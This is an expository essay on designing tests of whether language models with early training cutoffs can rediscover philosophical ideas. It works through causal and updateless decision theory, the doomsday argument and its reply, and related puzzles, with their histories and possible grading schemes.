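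A tester could pose a version of this problem to a pre-1931 model without giving the answer away. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would exhaust its cheap coal. The tester could ask whether people who burn the coal are wronging those who will live without it two centuries later. To find the problem, the model would have to notice that a different coal policy would change who met whom and when they had children, until none of the same people were born. It would need only facts about reproduction that were familiar well before 1930.

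### Ideas that several people had

Parfit, Thomas Schwartz and Robert Adams all published versions of the non-identity problem between 1976 and 1979, apparently independently. Causal decision theory and the doomsday argument also had several authors. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent discovery by more than one person is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such discoveries, of which 179 were made by two people and 51 by three. Merton suspected that many apparently solitary discoveries would also have been multiple if other researchers hadn't stopped work when they learned that someone had beaten them.

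A multiple discovery is an attractive target because more than one person reached the idea from what was then known. John von Neumann came close to taking a rediscovery test himself. He heard Gödel announce the first incompleteness theorem in September 1930 and had derived the second by November, then learned that Gödel already had it. The different versions of a multiple discovery also show a grader how much the wording of the same idea can vary.

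But when several people have the same idea at once, most of its parts are usually already in print. A model with a cutoff just before the discovery may only have to combine them, and the tester has more precursors to find. One way to deal with this is to test a series of models with progressively earlier cutoffs, like those Evans's forking method would produce, and find the earliest that succeeds. If a model with a cutoff thirty years before the discovery can make it, leftover fragments of the answer are a less likely explanation for its success.

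Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" shows why a tester needs more than one date for an idea. Ramsey treated probability as a person's degree of belief, measurable by the bets she would accept, and argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 60% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather.

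Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and died in January 1930, and his editor published it in 1931. Reprints often put "(1926)" after the title, so a filter that relies on this date would admit a 1931 text to a pre-1931 collection. Even a collection filtered by year of publication could contain some of Ramsey's ideas, because he had already presented some of the material in Cambridge and his listeners could have used it in print. A tester therefore needs the date of publication to exclude the essay, and the date of writing to give a model only what Ramsey had to work with. American copyright on works from 1931 ends on 1 January 2027, and a developer who then moved the cutoff forward by a year to include them could no longer use Ramsey's essay as a target.

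### Can a moral advance be a target?

Chalmers suggests that when philosophers converge on moral and political questions, such as whether all people are equal, they may be reflecting a change in society. The near-universal rejection of slavery would then be weaker evidence of a philosophical discovery, since people might have come to care about different things without learning anything new. In the 2020 survey, 26% of philosophers favoured moral anti-realism, and many of them would say there was no moral fact to discover.

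It is also hard to find a training cutoff that predates the idea that slavery is wrong. Aristotle, who defended slavery, discussed opponents who said that it rested only on force, and Gregory of Nyssa condemned the ownership of human beings in the fourth century. Both texts could be in the training data of a model trained only on text from before 1700. If that model condemned slavery, it would be choosing a minority view already in its data, which may show good judgment but isn't rediscovery.

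A conditional target is more promising. Many slaveholders of the eighteenth century said that all men have a natural right to liberty. A tester could give a model this principle and a defence of slavery from the same period, and ask whether a person can consistently hold both. Even someone who thinks there are no moral facts can judge the answer. This target has precursors too. In 1775, for example, Samuel Johnson mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty.

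A modern judge used in post-training could also teach a vintage model to condemn slavery without giving it any arguments, so the tester would have to ask the model about slavery before post-training.

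## What would a test on decision theory look like?

Decision theory is about how people should choose, given what they believe and want. Its problems come with payoffs, so a grader can check much of an answer by arithmetic. A test might ask an AI to rediscover causal decision theory, which philosophers worked out in the 1970s, or updateless decision theory, which dates from 2009. According to causal decision theory, you should judge an act by what it is likely to cause. Under updateless decision theory, you should follow the plan that was best before you received your evidence.

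### Newcomb's problem in 1969

The physicist William Newcomb invented his problem in 1960 but never published it. Robert Nozick heard it from a friend of Newcomb's and was the first to present it to philosophers in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969). In the problem, a closed box holds $1 million only if a predictor expected you to leave behind the $1,000 in an open box.

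| | Closed box holds $1 million | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Philosophers of the time could analyse this in two ways. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey had published in 1965, the value of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability given that you perform the act. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this gives the averages mentioned earlier:

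One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Philosophers now call this evidential decision theory, because it treats your act as evidence about what is in the closed box. The other analysis uses the principle of dominance, which is that you should choose one act over another if it is better whatever the facts are. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

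Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, and supported this with a case in which a gene causes a fatal disease and also inclines people towards academic careers. A man who would like to be an academic would be silly to play baseball instead in the hope of not having the gene, since his choice of career can't change his genes. A model given Nozick's work therefore already has the central idea of causal decision theory, but it lacks a general way to calculate the value of an act, because dominance gives no answer when each act is better in some circumstances and worse in others.

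### The missing formula

In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested a small change to Jeffrey's formula, which weights each payoff by its probability given the act. Stalnaker's version instead uses the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen." Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that the million is in the closed box. Your choice can't change what is in the box, so you should also think there is a 40% chance that you would get $1,001,000 if you took both boxes, and a 40% chance that you would get $1,000,000 if you took only the closed box. Taking both is then worth $401,000, and taking only the closed box is worth $400,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever probability you start with.

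Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's suggestion in a 1978 paper that compared the two kinds of expected value. Brian Skyrms, in a 1980 book, did without the conditionals and averaged over hypotheses about everything outside the chooser's control. Lewis argued in 1981 that these and other versions were essentially one theory. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula in this form:

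U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things you care about might depend on what you do. P(K) is your probability that K is true, and u(A, K) is the value of act A if K is true. The evidential formula would use the probability of K given A in place of P(K).

A case from Skyrms's book, quoted at length on the wiki page *Timeline of decision theory*, shows that the difference matters outside science fiction. Suppose that a lesion causes hardened arteries, that people with the lesion tend to eat more cholesterol, and that the cholesterol slightly slows the lesion's growth. Skyrms thought a man who believed this would be a fool to refuse eggs Benedict to "make it the case that he had not developed the lesion".

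Suppose, in a simplified version, that 80% of people who accept the eggs have the lesion, compared with 20% of those who refuse, and that breakfast is worth 1 point and the lesion is worth −100. The evidential formula gives −79 for eating and −20 for refusing, while the causal formula always makes eating one point better. Evidential theorists have a good reply. The man can notice his own appetite for eggs, which already tells him whatever his choice could about the lesion, so the evidential formula also favours eating. This reply is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may know more about your choice than you can learn by examining your own desires.

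The dates are better evidence that the pieces of the theory were available by 1970 than that an ordinary specialist would have put them together. Stalnaker had published the theory of conditionals he needed in 1968, and his letter came only three years after Nozick's paper. Four treatments appeared within a decade, but they were not independent discoveries, because Gibbard and Harper worked from Stalnaker's proposal and Lewis had received the letter. The people involved were also among the ablest philosophers of their generation.

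### Setting up the causal test

The natural cutoff is the end of 1969, just after Nozick's paper. None of the vintage models described so far has that cutoff, but a tester can put Newcomb's problem in the prompt without revealing the target, which is the formula that answers it. A reader in 1930 would have understood the boxes, the predictor and the idea of an average gain, so a model like talkie could take the test if the prompt also gave the two calculations above. The test would be harder for it than for a 1969 model, because its training data would not include Nozick's case of the gene.

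A tester could describe the problem, give both calculations, and ask the AI for a general method of valuing acts that explains which calculation goes wrong and why. The tester should not ask whether it matters if an act causes an outcome or merely indicates it, because that question would reveal the answer.

A model should earn no credit for its choice of boxes. A model that guesses would take both about half the time, and the dominance argument for taking both was in print by 1969. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends taking one box, makes a related point in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He says it is easy to think of arguments for taking one box, but hard to construct a coherent theory that does so without absurd results elsewhere.

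A follow-up question can distinguish a model that has found the causal formula from one that is repeating the dominance argument. Suppose that lifting the open box has a 1-in-2,000 chance of setting fire to whatever is in the closed one. Taking both boxes no longer dominates, because someone who started the fire could lose $1 million to gain $1,000, so the dominance argument can't settle the case. Under the causal formula, taking both is still better, because the expected loss from fire is at most $500 and the open box adds $1,000.

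The comparison model could be the same size and trained on text up to 1985. It should be able to apply the formula to the burning box after reading Lewis.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The second target starts from a case where both causal and evidential reasoners do badly on average. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov imagined that Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Omega says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails.

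Paying now seems to lose $100 for nothing. The coin has landed, and you will never meet Omega again. But someone comparing the two possible policies before the toss would get a different result:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. Nesov's case rules this out because you first hear of the deal after the coin has landed.

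Wei Dai proposed a theory that covers this case in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm with access to its own source code. For each output it might give, the algorithm works out what would happen in every program it has preferences about, including any that contain a copy of it. Omega's predictor is such a program, because it has to compute what the algorithm would do. If the algorithm outputs "pay" on tails, Omega predicts "pay" and gives it $10,000 on heads.

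In an ordinary calculation, you set the probability of heads to zero when you see tails. Dai's algorithm skips that step, so the heads branch keeps its weight of one half. The algorithm still takes evidence into account. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the task is to give the probability that the next ball drawn is red. The rule with the best average score is to state the fraction of remaining balls that are red, which is 3/8 after two red draws. Ordinary updating gives the same answer. The two methods give different answers only when something depends on what you would have done with evidence you didn't receive, or when you can't tell which of several situations you are in.

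Dai's first version chose the best output for one input at a time, and in February 2010 he corrected it to choose a whole policy at once. Suppose that you have been copied, that the copies have the numbers 1 and 2, and that both win money if one chooses A and the other B. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer A to B until it knows what copy 2 will do. The policy "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" solves the problem. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the corrected version formally. For every policy f, the agent computes

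EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

and follows the policy with the highest total. E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives it on the assumption that it follows f, and U(E) is how much the agent values it.

A grader would have to decide whether to require the 2010 correction. Accepting either version seems fair, since Dai's first post already contains the refusal to update, the part of the theory that most people find strange.

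### The absent-minded driver

An older puzzle looks like a second test of the same idea. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man planning his drive home from a bar. Leaving the highway at the first exit takes him somewhere disastrous (payoff 0), leaving at the second takes him home (payoff 4), and driving past both takes him to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

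He can't plan to get home for certain, because any fixed plan has him do the same thing at both exits. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest when p is 2/3 and is then worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth only 1.

Now suppose he reaches an exit. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he should think it 60% likely that he is at the first. Recalculating the best value of p with that belief gives 1/3. But with that plan he would reach the second exit less often, so his belief should change, and the next calculation gives p = 1/2. If he keeps revising, p settles at 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. He has learned nothing he didn't expect when he left the bar, yet revising his plan has made him worse off.

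The driver is a poor test of updateless reasoning, however, because reasoners who aren't updateless can also reach the best plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any inconsistency between the driver's plan and his reasoning at an exit. They argue that a driver at an exit controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If this exit is the first, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and leaving is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. Given a 60% chance that this exit is the first and a 40% chance that it is the second, continuing and leaving are both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein replied that their aim had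 been to expose weaknesses in the usual model of such problems.

A tester could still use the driver problem as a control. Someone who updates on her evidence can reach 4/3 by the argument above but will normally refuse to pay Omega. If a model solves the driver problem but never considers the policy of paying, it can handle forgetfulness and probability but hasn't found Dai's idea.

### What was already in print

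Dai described his 2009 post as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and some of his own, and many of its parts were older than the forum. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald's statistical theory already evaluated whole rules for turning data into decisions. In 1990, Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", which means carrying out a good plan even when you would otherwise prefer to drop it. *Timeline of decision theory* also lists David Gauthier, who advocated choosing among whole policies in 1994.

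Other work had connected a person's choice with choices made elsewhere. Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that people who know they reason identically should cooperate, because whatever one of them decides, the others will decide too. Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent second box. As Yudkowsky describes it in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), the predictor puts in the $1 million only if it expects that you would leave the $1,000 behind whether you saw the second box full or empty.

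Dai had also posted an early version himself in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (Dai, 2006), an email to a public mailing list. He proposed that an ideal decision maker find the mathematical structures that contain her, decide which ones she cares about, and deduce how each option would affect each one. This still falls short of the target because it counts only structures that contain her present moment, so it isn't clear that it would count a world in which the coin landed heads and nobody asked her for money.

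The most damaging precursor is a May 2007 blog post by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. It describes the ideas of Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, who proposed choosing the plan for all your future decisions that has the highest expected value now, and then sticking to it. Von Korff also had a version of Nesov's case. Every day a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god, and the god gives him a gold coin only if he would have given a beggar a penny. Under von Korff's rule, the traveller gives the beggar the penny.

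A cutoff at the end of 2008 would therefore be much too late. It excludes Nesov and Dai, but a model could have read both the rule and the example in Easwaran's post. After that post, Dai mostly had to state the rule for algorithms, use shared computation to explain why a choice in one place bears on events in another, and see how much the rule could cover. The last part was substantial. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Sleeping Beauty, uncertainty about mathematics, and how to make decisions if every possible world exists. Noticing that one idea bears on such different problems is a philosophical achievement, but it would be hard to grade.

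A cutoff at the end of 2005 would remove Easwaran's post, Drescher's book and Dai's email. Moving the cutoff back to 1982 would also remove Hofstadter and McClennen but keep Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory. The model might still have read a 1975 article in which Gauthier argued that rational people would choose their dispositions as well as their individual acts. The tester could use a series of cutoffs to see which of these texts a model needs before it proposes the rule.

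### Is either theory settled?

Philosophers do not agree that causal decision theory is correct. In the 2020 survey, 39% took both boxes, and the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that 31.2% took one. The gap is wider among specialists. A LessWrong post, *Newcomb's Problem: A problem for Causal Decision Theories*, reports that 61% of the decision theorists who answered a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, took both boxes and 26% took one. A tester can't treat one-boxing as an error when about a quarter of decision theorists would do it.

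Some philosophers who take both boxes also have doubts about the causal theory. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, describes Andy Egan's 2007 counterexamples as compelling and proposes a replacement that stays as close to the causal theory as possible. In one of Egan's cases, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't one, and sure that only a psychopath would press the button. He should press it according to the causal formula, because pressing won't make him a psychopath. Most people think he shouldn't, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath and will die.

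Updateless decision theory has much less support. Most of the published criticism concerns a close relative, functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017. On this theory, you should act as if you were choosing the output of the mathematical function that your decision process computes, everywhere that function is computed. So in Newcomb's problem you should take one box, because the predictor computed the same function when it predicted your choice.

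The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects functional decision theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, he says, the rational choice is to take both, since you can see that this gets you $1,000 more. He argues that one-boxers usually end up richer only because the predictor rewards them for choosing irrationally. In another case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. The man values his own existence, and he would probably not exist if the theory had told his father not to have children. So the theory implies that he should have children too, although nothing he does can affect whether he was born.

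In 2019, William MacAskill added a case in which you must choose one of two boxes. The right box costs $100 and the left box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would choose the right. She left a note saying that she did predict this, so the bomb is there. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. According to functional decision theory, you should choose the left box and burn to death. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because you could save your life for $100.

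The theory's defenders reply that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it. A policy of taking the right box always costs $100, while a policy of taking the left is free but kills you in one case in a trillion trillion. Unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion, taking the left is the better policy to adopt beforehand. The arithmetic is correct, but MacAskill objects that you are already in the unlucky case and know it. The dispute is over whether to judge the choice from before or after you learn about the bomb, so repeating the calculation can't settle it.

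Soares answers a different worry in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*. He thinks his decision procedure controls the future ahead of each place where it runs, including inside a predictor. He doesn't think that he, as a whole person, controls the past. This view makes one-boxing less mysterious, but it doesn't show that a person who can see a bomb should care how well the procedure does in other places.

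A variant of the case also gives a stronger argument for paying Omega than Nesov's average does. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, and someone who refuses gets nothing. A critic can still answer, as Schwarz does about the transparent boxes, that Omega is rewarding a kind of person rather than a rational act.

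Even Dai, who invented UDT, has become less confident in it. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalls that the theory looked more like a clear advance early on, when it seemed to solve several problems at once. A tester who treated "pay Omega" as the right answer would ask a model to take a side that most decision theorists have not taken.

### A conditional target

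The tester can avoid this dispute by asking which policy has the higher expected value before the evidence arrives, since both sides agree on the answer. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential reasoners refuse to pay Omega once the coin has landed but would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. Schwarz likewise calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit in advance to taking one box should do so.

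The question must specify that "beforehand" means before the prediction as well as before the toss. Suppose Omega made its prediction last year and will toss the coin tonight. A causal reasoner who hears of the deal this morning has no reason to commit to paying, since nothing she does today can change last year's prediction. An updateless reasoner would pay anyway. If the question omits the date of the prediction, the right answer again depends on which of these disputed theories is correct.

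The value of a policy of paying Omega also depends on which other beings you might meet. An early commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy when 4,950(1 − q) > 10,000q, or when q is below about 33%. The prompt therefore has to say that Omega is the only such being or give the probability of meeting the others.

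For causal decision theory, the equivalent target is a formula for the value of an act's expected effects, and an account of how it differs from Jeffrey's formula. A model that gave both, and explained that the two formulas rank the options differently in Newcomb's problem, would pass even if it then chose one box. Evidential theorists accept that the causal formula measures something, and deny only that it is the right guide to action.

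However, the conditional question about Omega is too easy. Any eighteenth-century gambler could have calculated that the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. The hard part was thinking to compare policies after the coin had landed, and a prompt that contains the word "policy" already suggests that comparison. A better prompt would describe Omega's request and ask for every consideration that bears on it. The model would get credit for noticing that paying is favored before the toss but not after it, for calculating the expected value from both points of view, and for stating a general rule that covers other cases. Its final decision about the $100 would not affect the score.

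Even this version leaves out the most distinctive claim in Dai's theory, that you should pay after seeing tails, and his explanation of how one algorithm's output can matter in several places. A model could pass with an explanation quite different from Dai's, like the one in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which treats paying as a way of cooperating with your past self and not as part of decision theory. The grader should accept that answer if it includes the comparison of policies.

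## What would a test on anthropic reasoning look like?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist, or from where or when you find yourself. Suppose you want to know how often life appears on habitable planets, and the only one you have examined is Earth. Finding life here isn't evidence that life is common or that it is rare, because your own planet must have life on it either way. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced the term "anthropic principle" in the 1970s, wanted people to correct for this kind of bias.

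Both sides of a long dispute in anthropic reasoning can accept a certain result about the doomsday argument. That argument is that, given the number of people born so far, humanity will probably die out sooner than we think. The result is conditional, like the value of a policy of paying Omega, but it is harder to find.

### The doomsday argument

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) uses an estimate that about 60 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity has only two possible futures, and they seem equally likely. In the short future, humanity dies out after 200 billion people have lived. In the long one, it survives until 200 trillion have lived.

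Now take your own birth rank into account. If you are a random member of the human race, your chance of being the 60-billionth person is 1 in 200 billion in the short future and 1 in 200 trillion in the long one. Your rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is small. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(short future) = (½ × 1/200 billion) / (½ × 1/200 billion + ½ × 1/200 trillion) = 1000/1001

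or about 99.9%. Someone who began by giving the short future only a 1% chance would end up giving it 91%. Nobody has discovered a new asteroid or a new disease in the meantime.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the premise the self-sampling assumption. As *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes it, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your "reference class", roughly the set of beings you might have been. It is hard to say who belongs in this set. Olum imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in numbered rooms however it lands. If it lands tails, God also creates 990 chimpanzees in further rooms. A human in room 7 should be 99% sure of heads if chimpanzees are in her reference class, and 50% sure if they aren't. Her answer depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees, although she knows that she isn't one.

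### The reply

The usual reply is to update on your existence before you update on your birth rank. The long future contains a thousand times as many people, so you might think you were a thousand times more likely to exist in it. If so, your existence favours the long future by 1,000 to 1. Your early birth rank then favours the short future by the same factor, so the two updates cancel.

| | Short future | Long future |
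|---|---|---|
| Odds from ordinary evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Odds once you count your existence as evidence | 1 | 1,000 |
| Odds once you also know your birth rank | 1 | 1 |

The doomsday argument divides the probability of each possible total number of people, N, by N, because only one of those people has your rank. The reply multiplies it by N, because that many people exist in that future. The two factors cancel exactly for any starting odds and any totals, provided that your rank is possible in each future.

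Bostrom calls the extra step the self-indication assumption, which is that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, explain the arithmetic with houses. Suppose one road has ten houses and another has a thousand. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010 and it is the seventh from the north end of its road, it is equally likely to be on either road, since each road has exactly one such house. But if you toss a coin to choose a road and then pick a random house on it, a seventh house is 99% likely to be on the short road.

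Everyone agrees about the houses, but they disagree about which procedure resembles being born. The philosopher John Leslie, the doomsday argument's main defender, thinks the reply treats us as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with a better chance of getting a body if there were more of them. Olum answers that the doomsday argument rests on a stranger assumption, that you in particular were bound to exist however the coin landed, while most of the extra people in the long future were not.

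Each side can also point to implausible consequences of the other's reasoning. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding without killing everyone, and that we resolve to colonise space if it does, so that a thousand times as many people will eventually live. Doomsday reasoning lowers the chance of an explosion to below 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us. Olum uses this example, adapted from Bostrom, to reject the doomsday argument.

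Bostrom argues against the self-indication assumption with the example of a philosopher who hears that physicists are about to test two theories of the universe, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Olum mostly accepts this conclusion, though he suggests that theories proposing larger universes might deserve less initial credence. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* concludes that anyone who wants to avoid the doomsday argument needs an alternative to the self-indication assumption.

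*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* takes an intermediate position, weighting by numbers of people when the uncertainty is about a chance event but not when it is about which theory is true. On this view, if you knew that species like ours had a 50% chance of dying early, learning your birth rank would not change that figure. If instead you thought every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, learning your birth rank would raise the probability of dying early to about 86%. A tester therefore can't mark "doom is likely" or "doom is no likelier than before" as correct. The cancellation is a safer answer to mark as correct, because it is only a claim about what follows if you accept both assumptions. Kopf and colleagues, who derived it in detail, say they cannot claim to have proved the doomsday argument wrong.

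### Who thought of it first?

Carter conceived the doomsday argument around 1981, about fifteen years before Bostrom described it in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996). He lectured on it but did not publish it at the time. Leslie, working "only from rumours" of Carter's version, published the argument in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society* in May 1989. The physicist Holger Nielsen published a version that year, in a paper whose title mentions only particle physics. J. Richard Gott published his version in *Nature* in 1993. Kopf and colleagues describe Nielsen and Gott as independent discoverers, so this is another multiple discovery.

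*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography from 2002, credits Dennis Dieks with first suggesting the reply, in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992. Leslie answered him on the next pages of the same issue, in *Doomsday revisited*. Leslie also stated the reply in *Mind* that year, in order to reject it. As he put it, a larger race offers more opportunities to be born into it, and this "counterbalances" the improbability of being born early.

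Kopf and colleagues say they worked out the cancellation before finding that Leslie had discussed it. But they had talked with Leslie at length about the doomsday argument, and they cite his answer to Dieks but not Dieks's article. They may well have found the cancellation themselves, but only after someone else had introduced them to the problem. Olum later defended it too, but he credits Dieks, so that isn't another rediscovery.

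### A test on the cancellation

These dates suggest a cutoff at the end of 1991. The doomsday argument had been in print for two and a half years by then, and the reply apparently hadn't been published. A tester would first have to read Leslie's articles from 1989 and 1990 to check that none of them contains the reply, even as an objection to be answered. If one does, the cutoff has to move back to the end of 1988.

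As with Newcomb's problem, the prompt can supply the doomsday argument, so an older model such as talkie could take the test. Bayes's rule was familiar long before 1930, but people then usually called such reasoning "inverse probability", so the prompt should use that name. The prompt should also ask about a human, since a language model has no birth rank.

The tester could describe the two futures, set out the calculation that leads to 99.9%, and ask whether the conclusion follows. The prompt has to state that humans are the only intelligent species, because otherwise the argument loses its force. Even Leslie and Bostrom agree that if short-lived and long-lived populations both exist, a random observer is more likely to belong to a long-lived one.

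The starting odds are harder to word. "The two futures are equally likely" could describe the odds for someone who has considered only wars, diseases and asteroids, or for someone who has also allowed for the fact that she exists. Kopf and colleagues give these two quantities different symbols, and their result depends on the distinction. A prompt that explained it would reveal most of the answer. The tester could instead say that scientists who have studied the dangers judge the two futures equally likely, and leave the model to notice that this might not be the right number to use in the argument.

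A passing answer would identify that step, explain what would justify changing the odds there, and show that the two adjustments cancel whatever the totals are. It should also state that the cancellation depends on a disputable assumption about one's own existence. A model could still predict doom and pass if it explained why it rejected the assumption.

A model should get no credit for merely rejecting the 99.9%. Olum points out that including both adjustments gives the same result as including neither. A model that ignores birth rank will therefore also arrive at even odds. A follow-up question could catch this by asking what odds a woman should give the two futures if she knows that she is human but has forgotten when she was born and has no idea how many people came before her. A model that has found the cancellation can say that the new assumption makes the long future a thousand times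 more likely until she learns her birth rank. A model that has ignored both adjustments will say the odds are even, and won't be able to explain what learning her birth rank would then do.

The houses problem would make a good control. If a model can't solve both versions, it lacks the probability theory for the test. If it solves both but accepts the doomsday argument without comment, it can do the calculations but hasn't seen that a person can also be chosen in two ways.

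The grader must also accept other routes to the same point. In *The Probability of Doom*, Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it relates one probability to another without determining either. In *Reasoning about the future* (Dieks, 2007), he argues that our ordinary estimates of the danger already reflect our place in history. If 50% is the right estimate for someone who knows her birth rank, she should have favoured the long future by 1,000 to 1 before learning it. This is the same cancellation worked backwards, and a model that gives this argument with the arithmetic should pass.

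### Noticing the argument when nobody has posed it

It would be harder for a model to come up with the doomsday argument itself. The mathematics has been available since the eighteenth century, and anyone who wondered how long humanity would last could have tried it. The conclusion can't have been very obvious if so few people thought of it in two centuries. Carter calls it "rather obvious" in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (Carter, 2004), but he complains in the same talk that Freeman Dyson, one of the best physicists alive at the time, refused to accept it.

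For the doomsday argument, the cutoff must come before Carter's lectures, because rumours of them were enough to lead Leslie to the argument. A cutoff at the end of 1973 would be safer, since it would also exclude the paper in which Carter introduced the anthropic principle. Talkie has a pre-1931 cutoff, so it could try both targets. The tester should give it the doomsday argument, the harder target, first and in a separate conversation, because the prompt for the cancellation contains that argument.

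A prompt might ask what evidence bears on how long the human race will last. The model would need an estimate of how many people have lived, which it probably couldn't make for itself. But supplying only that figure would be like giving BACON only the two columns it needed, so the tester could include it among other facts, such as the amount of coal remaining, the death rates of past epidemics and the expected life of the sun. To pass, the model would have to treat a person's position in human history as evidence about the length of that history, and say whether it suggests a longer or shorter future.

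An answer could use time instead of counting people, as Gott's version does. He reasoned that we are 95% likely to be living in the middle 95% of our species' history. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, they should then last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Most people would find this less alarming than the 99.9% figure, but it relies on the same idea and should pass.

Gott's rule is unusual in that people can test it on things other than humanity. Gott applied it to the runs of Broadway shows, with apparent success. Olum examined shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that the rule underestimates how long the newest ones will run. It does better with shows that have already run for a while, partly because two errors offset each other. Gott assumed an unrealistic spread of possible lifetimes, and he ignored the fact that a long-running show is more likely to be playing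 on the day you look. Correcting the second error is the same step as the reply to the doomsday argument. So a model that proposed Gott's rule could then find the reply by thinking about theatres, without deciding what it means for a person to have been likely to exist.

### Why Sleeping Beauty is a poor target

Sleeping Beauty is better known than the cancellation, but much less suitable for a test. In the usual version, Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday. If a fair coin lands heads, researchers wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

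Over 1,000 runs, one would expect these numbers:

| | Heads | Tails | Share that are heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 500 | 500 | 1/2 |
| Wakings | 500 | 1,000 | 1/3 |

Both rows are right, and philosophers disagree about which answers the question. Adam Elga defended 1/3 in 2000. He argued that if Beauty learns it is Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, since the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. If she learns that the coin landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So the three possible wakings (heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday) are equally likely, and the coin landed heads in only one of them.

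David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty rightly thought that heads had a probability of 1/2. She also knew that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so waking gives her no new evidence about the coin. Lewis accepted that, on this view, she has to raise the probability of heads to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

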